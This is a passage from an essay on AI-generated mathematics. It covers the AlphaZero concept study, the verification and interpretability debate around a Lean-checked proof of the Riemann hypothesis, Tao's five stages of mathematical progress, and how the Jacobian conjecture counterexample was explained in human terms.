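2. *Keep what can be taught.* They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept. If it then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions of that kind, the concept was teachable.
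3. *Keep what is new.* They compared the concepts with patterns in AlphaZero's games and in games between people, and kept those that fitted AlphaZero's games better.
4. *Teach people.* Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts.

All four grandmasters solved a larger share of the positions after the lesson than before, though some improved much more than others. They had seen only examples, with no explanation in words, and the test positions were new to them, so they can't have been repeating memorised moves.

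The study tested only four grandmasters and had no control group that took the same tests without the lesson. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice, or from realising that the puzzles tended to have quiet and surprising answers. The study also counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so it measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the grandmasters went on to win more games. Nobody could state the concepts exactly, either. A player may recognise when a certain kind of sacrifice works without being able to say why, which is a real skill but harder to teach than a rule.

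Still, the result is relevant to whether machines have ideas that people can't grasp. AlphaZero developed these concepts without human help, and strong human players appear to have learned some of them in a short course.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Yates thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be mathematics' "Move 37 moment". The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from the expected number.

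Mathematicians already knew how to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 10 has at most ten roots, but it has at most two if each is repeated five times, as in (x − 1)⁵(x − 2)⁵. So one can show that a set of points is small by building a function of limited degree that has a root repeated many times at every point in the set. But repeated roots involve derivatives, and it isn't clear what it would mean to differentiate a whole number.

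Alpöge steered the work towards a setting where two newer ideas served a similar purpose. Claude then proposed the long chain of theta lifts, in which each link stands in for one more repetition of a root. Alpöge has said he is not an expert in some of the theory used in this part of the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta's account of months of expert-guided work, whereas most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

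Alpöge published the proof on 20 November as Lean code, with no paper. Eight days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any such code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them the next day:

1. *Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?* The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
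2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* An author could change a definition so that the words stay the same but the claim becomes trivial. Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. *Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean?* Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

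Rubinstein ran his own check of all 175,187 files and published the scripts so others could repeat it. The theorems depended on about 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results, but on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Six checkers also accepted Sernau's compact version within a day of its release.

Nobody had to understand the proof to carry out any of these checks.

### What mathematicians could explain by early December

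On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) posted *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a note that ranked three results by how "digested" they were. Alpöge had produced all three with AI, two of them with other mathematicians. A proof about the equations for a fluid without friction came first because its authors had written it up for people to read. A proof about fluids with friction came second; its general strategy was clear, but it needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof came last. From a first look, it seemed to use the full power of several advanced areas of modern number theory, and Tao expected digestion to take some time. He found it helpful that there was a human author to ask.

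Alpöge's written version was no substitute for a paper. Landymore reports that it was about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge later called his earlier figure of more than 250,000 a joke.

Rubinstein's guide gives a fair picture of what people could explain. It shows how the hypothesis follows from the difficult first step, the limit on certain sums over the primes, and it works through the simplest case in full. But it reduces that step to the thirteen unproved statements. So mathematicians could say what the step achieves and why it implies the hypothesis, but they could not fully explain in ordinary mathematical terms why it works. They were keen to learn, and hundreds crowded into the lecture theatre when Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

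Length is one reason for the difficulty, and an unfamiliar style of proof may be another. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results cited in AI and human proofs. By this measure, separate AI attempts, even from different models, resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human proofs. The AI proofs were more likely to diverge from the human ones when the proofs were more complex. An expert will find less that is familiar in a proof that uses unusual results, though this alone doesn't make it impossible to follow.

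### Whether an unexplained proof is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede believe the Riemann hypothesis still lacks a proper proof. They had given the fullest version of their argument two months earlier, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Combining that essay, *After Math* (2026), with their later one gives the following argument:

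1. A proof should give a mathematician reasons of her own to believe a theorem. In principle she can check it by herself, without taking anybody's word for it.
2. Mathematicians also want a proof to tell them what makes the theorem true. It should contain ideas that they can grasp, explain to other experts and use on further problems.
3. A formal proof can make a theorem certain without conveying any such ideas, because a computer can check every step without understanding the argument.
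4. Correctness and intelligibility used to come together, since nobody could write a very complicated proof without first grasping its main ideas. AI can now produce correct proofs that nobody understands.
5. A genuine proof has to be both correct and intelligible.
6. So AI has given us an answer to the question of whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not yet a proof of it.

Many mathematicians would reject the fifth step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and says that reliability is what matters to him. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, quotes David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from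 two earlier ones, A and "if A then B". Hilbert's definition doesn't mention readers, so by this standard Alpöge's code is a proof, and the Riemann hypothesis became a theorem in November 2026 whether or not anyone understands why it holds.

This reply seems right about what has been established. As Yates points out, hundreds of earlier theorems assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them now hold without that assumption. Someone who uses one of these results doesn't need to know why the hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof secures certainty, so they can hardly object. Their view also implies that if mathematicians don't fully understand the proof until 2028, nobody will have proved the hypothesis before then, which would be a strange thing to say. It is simpler to say that Alpöge and Claude proved it in 2026 and that other people explained it later.

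The first step is also a weaker objection to formal proofs than it may seem. A mathematician who runs a checker has to trust a computer, but she can repeat the check on another machine with another program. Reading a long traditional proof also requires trust, both in the papers it cites and in her own attention throughout. A readable argument may still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months, and that within about eight hours several people had written in with problems that AI models had helped them find.

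A Lean check can also mislead people who care only about the written argument. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result didn't correspond to the written proof published with it. Anyone who studied the written proof would have been reading an argument that Lean had not checked.

De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing about what mathematicians want. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, explained that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". De Toffoli and Duede compare OpenAI's result with the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) describes a more serious version of this comparison.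 In 1999 the mathematician Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that would answer any mathematical question. Rav thought a proof is valuable for much more than its last line, because it also contains methods, strategies and connections to other problems, and a machine that gave only answers would supply none of these.

But a Lean proof contains the whole argument, unlike PYTHIAGORA or the number 42. Although the proof is hard to read, people can extract its methods with enough work, and Rubinstein has already extracted some of them.

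The Association for Human Mathematics said in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. No long proof can offer full certainty, and the Lean community checked this one more thoroughly than journal referees normally would. The complaint about responsibility is harder to dismiss, because people can ask an author who understands her proof whether the method extends to a related problem, and a proof checker can't answer that.

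### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument fifty years ago. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They then used the computer to show, for each arrangement, that a map containing it could not be the smallest, so no map needs a fifth colour.

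The list had well over a thousand entries. Other people could rerun the program, but Enayat explains that no one could realistically read through the cases as they would an ordinary proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this challenged common assumptions about how we know mathematical truths. Some mathematicians were disappointed because so many separate cases gave them no sense of why four colours are enough.

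Mathematicians came to accept the theorem and use it. In the 1990s, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas cut the list to 633 arrangements, still far too many to check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, which removed the worry about mistakes in the original programs. This work made the proof shorter and more reliable but not much more illuminating, and for decades nobody found a proof that a person could check without a computer.

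The same worry changed how mathematicians deal with proofs that are too large to referee. In 1998 Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on a great deal of computer calculation, and after years of work the referees said they were 99 per cent certain it was right. Hales then led a long project to produce a formal proof, which he and his colleagues finished in 2014. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) reports that OpenAI needed 17 hours to verify its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, and that the cost of this kind of verification has since fallen by four orders of magnitude.

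The precedent of the four-colour proof supports the view that people will accept the Riemann proof before they understand it, but it is a weaker guide to whether they will come to understand it. Appel and Haken understood their own strategy and used the computer to check the cases, whereas Claude supplied much of the strategy for the Riemann proof. But the four-colour proof may give little insight because it consists mostly of separate cases, and the Riemann proof seems to have more structure, since its long chain repeats one kind of step.

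### Tao's five stages

In July 2026 Tao gave a public lecture on AI at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the subject's main conference, and published it as an essay in August. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, asked what mathematicians are trying to achieve when they solve problems. He began with the obvious answer, that they want to solve as many problems as possible, and kept correcting it as he found ways in which it could go wrong. He ended up with five stages:

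1. *Generation.* Someone produces a proof. If this were the only aim, a flood of wrong proofs would count as success, and mathematicians already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of famous conjectures.
2. *Verification.* Someone checks that the proof is right. It may still be a proof that nobody understands, including the person who prompted the AI.
3. *Exposition.* Someone explains the proof clearly. Even a clear proof contributes little if nobody takes it up.
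4. *Acceptance by the community.* Other mathematicians digest the proof, value it and use it in their own work.
5. *Absorption into standard theory.* Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one and teach it to students from textbooks.

Solving problems used to be a good sign of progress at every stage, because someone who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, attracted colleagues and trained students. Tao thinks AI will weaken this connection. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. AI companies have strong reasons to aim for results that are easy to announce, such as the number of problems solved.

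Tao thinks the last stages now matter most because AI has sped up the first ones. In one independent trial in 2026, four AI systems tried ten unpublished research problems. For seven of them, at least one system gave an essentially sound solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. So proofs will pile up faster than people can write them up, referee them and turn them into theory. A database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has offered to vouch for. In the lecture, Tao warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and within four months they had one.

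Absorption is also the stage that benefits people most. Many applications become possible only after mathematicians fully understand the theory behind them, and AI systems learn from the textbooks and standard theories this process produced.

Tao argues that a proof can be too polished. When people write up a proof, the parts they found hard tend to show, for example in an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so the reader knows where to slow down. As a young man, Tao scribbled frustrated notes all over a difficult paper by Jean Bourgain, but he learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers. AI writing often makes routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Authors can also help readers by describing their false starts. AI tools reveal little about theirs, though that might be easy to improve. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed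 during earlier work on the zeta function. A good account of why the most promising ones failed could be very useful to a student.

Tao concludes that a result should not be published if its authors can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that people should regard a proof no human can properly explain as "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it. This is milder than De Toffoli and Duede's position, since Tao can accept that an unexplained proof settles the question. By Tao's rule, Alpöge's result was incomplete in early December. Alpöge seems to agree, since he has said that he has only taken a step and means to understand the argument, speak about it and write it up properly.

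Changing what mathematicians work on would also mean changing what they get credit for. Tao wants less emphasis on being the first to prove something and more on explaining, refereeing and reworking proofs. He cites Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) on the need for such a change. Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have received until now.

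The last stage is less certain to remain human. Tao calls it the stage least open to optimisation by AI, because it depends on broad agreement among people. But part of the work is finding a better proof than the first one, and Claude has already helped Sernau's team shorten the Riemann proof drastically. Nobody would teach from the compact version, but machines may soon be able to propose good textbook versions, which would leave people to decide which to adopt.

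### How mathematicians digested the Jacobian counterexample

One machine discovery of 2026 is already partway through these stages. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a point with coordinates x, y and z into a new point. The *Jacobian* of a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the Jacobian is never zero, two points that are close enough together can't land on the same spot. The conjecture was that, in that case, no two points could land on the same spot, however far apart.

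Alpöge announced in July that the Jacobian conjecture was false, in a casual post on X reported by Monash Lens in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. A Lean check of the counterexample appeared the same day, and Ramos and his colleagues dated their own check, in a different proof system, to the next day.

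The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this with school arithmetic. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions, though it remains open in two.

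The check is quick but explains nothing. For the Jacobian of a map of this degree to be constant, more than 1,300 coefficients have to vanish, and a general map of the same degree has only 360 coefficients to adjust. An unaided search would be very unlikely to find one. Other mathematicians soon explained the example in geometric terms, and Tao then rewrote the explanation with as few apparent miracles as he could. He published the result on his blog, What's new, as *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It goes roughly like this:

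1. *Start with multiplication.* Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics arise in three different ways. For example, (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is x − 1 times a quadratic, but it is also x − 2 times a different quadratic, and x − 3 times a third. So multiplication sends three separate inputs to the same output, which is what a counterexample has to do.
2. *Remove a trivial ambiguity.* Doubling the linear polynomial and halving the quadratic one leaves the product unchanged, so infinitely many nearby inputs also share an output. Tao removes this problem by requiring a quantity called the *resultant* to equal 1. The resultant is zero exactly when the two polynomials have a root in common.
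3. *Check nearby inputs.* Because the resultant isn't zero, the root of the linear polynomial is separate from the roots of the quadratic. If both polynomials change slightly, their roots move only slightly. One can therefore still tell which root of the product came from the linear polynomial, and so recover both factors. Two inputs that are close together never give the same product.
4. *Cut down to three dimensions.* A linear polynomial has two coefficients and a quadratic has three, which makes five numbers. The condition on the resultant leaves four dimensions of freedom. Tao then considers only products in which one particular coefficient is 1, and this leaves three.
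5. *Straighten the space of inputs.* The conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, but the remaining inputs form what looks like a curved surface inside a five-dimensional one. Tao shows that a polynomial change of coordinates flattens it. Written in the new coordinates, multiplication becomes Claude's map, apart from trivial changes.

The fifth step is the surprising one. If a and b are the coefficients of the linear polynomial and c, d and e those of the quadratic, the inputs have to satisfy ad + bc = 1 and a²e − abd + cb² = 1. When a isn't zero, a, b and c determine d and e. When a is zero, the equations reduce to bc = 1 and cb² = 1, so b = c = 1, and d and e can be anything. The inputs therefore form a plane for every value of a, and Tao shows that the planes fit together smoothly. There are essentially three ways to choose the condition in the fourth step, and the trick works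 for only one of them. Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

The digestion is therefore incomplete, but a reader can now see that the three colliding points come from three ways of factoring one cubic. The coefficients in the map also no longer look arbitrary, because the calculation produces them. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen instead start from the formula and explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in it, but they leave the coefficients as an open problem. Tao also replaced the standard approach to the last step, which uses modern algebraic geometry, with estimates of the kind he uses in his own field. An algebraist might find the standard approach clearer, so there may be no single way to put a machine's idea into human terms.

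Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, opposes any use of AI in mathematics and says that Tao's digestion was a report of AI-generated thoughts. He compares mathematicians who work like this with a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to score a point from the two games, though he only relays moves. Weinreich overstates what Tao disclosed, which was using a chatbot to discuss aspects of the problem and confirm several calculations. Tao also wrote up the argument himself, which Weinreich recommends as a way to understand it.

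Weinreich's chess story suggests a good test of whether someone has understood a machine's proof. The novice in the story would be lost as soon as one grandmaster left the room. A mathematician who has understood the Jacobian counterexample should be able to continue working without the chatbot, for instance by building a new example from polynomials of higher degree or by explaining why the same idea doesn't settle the two-dimensional case.
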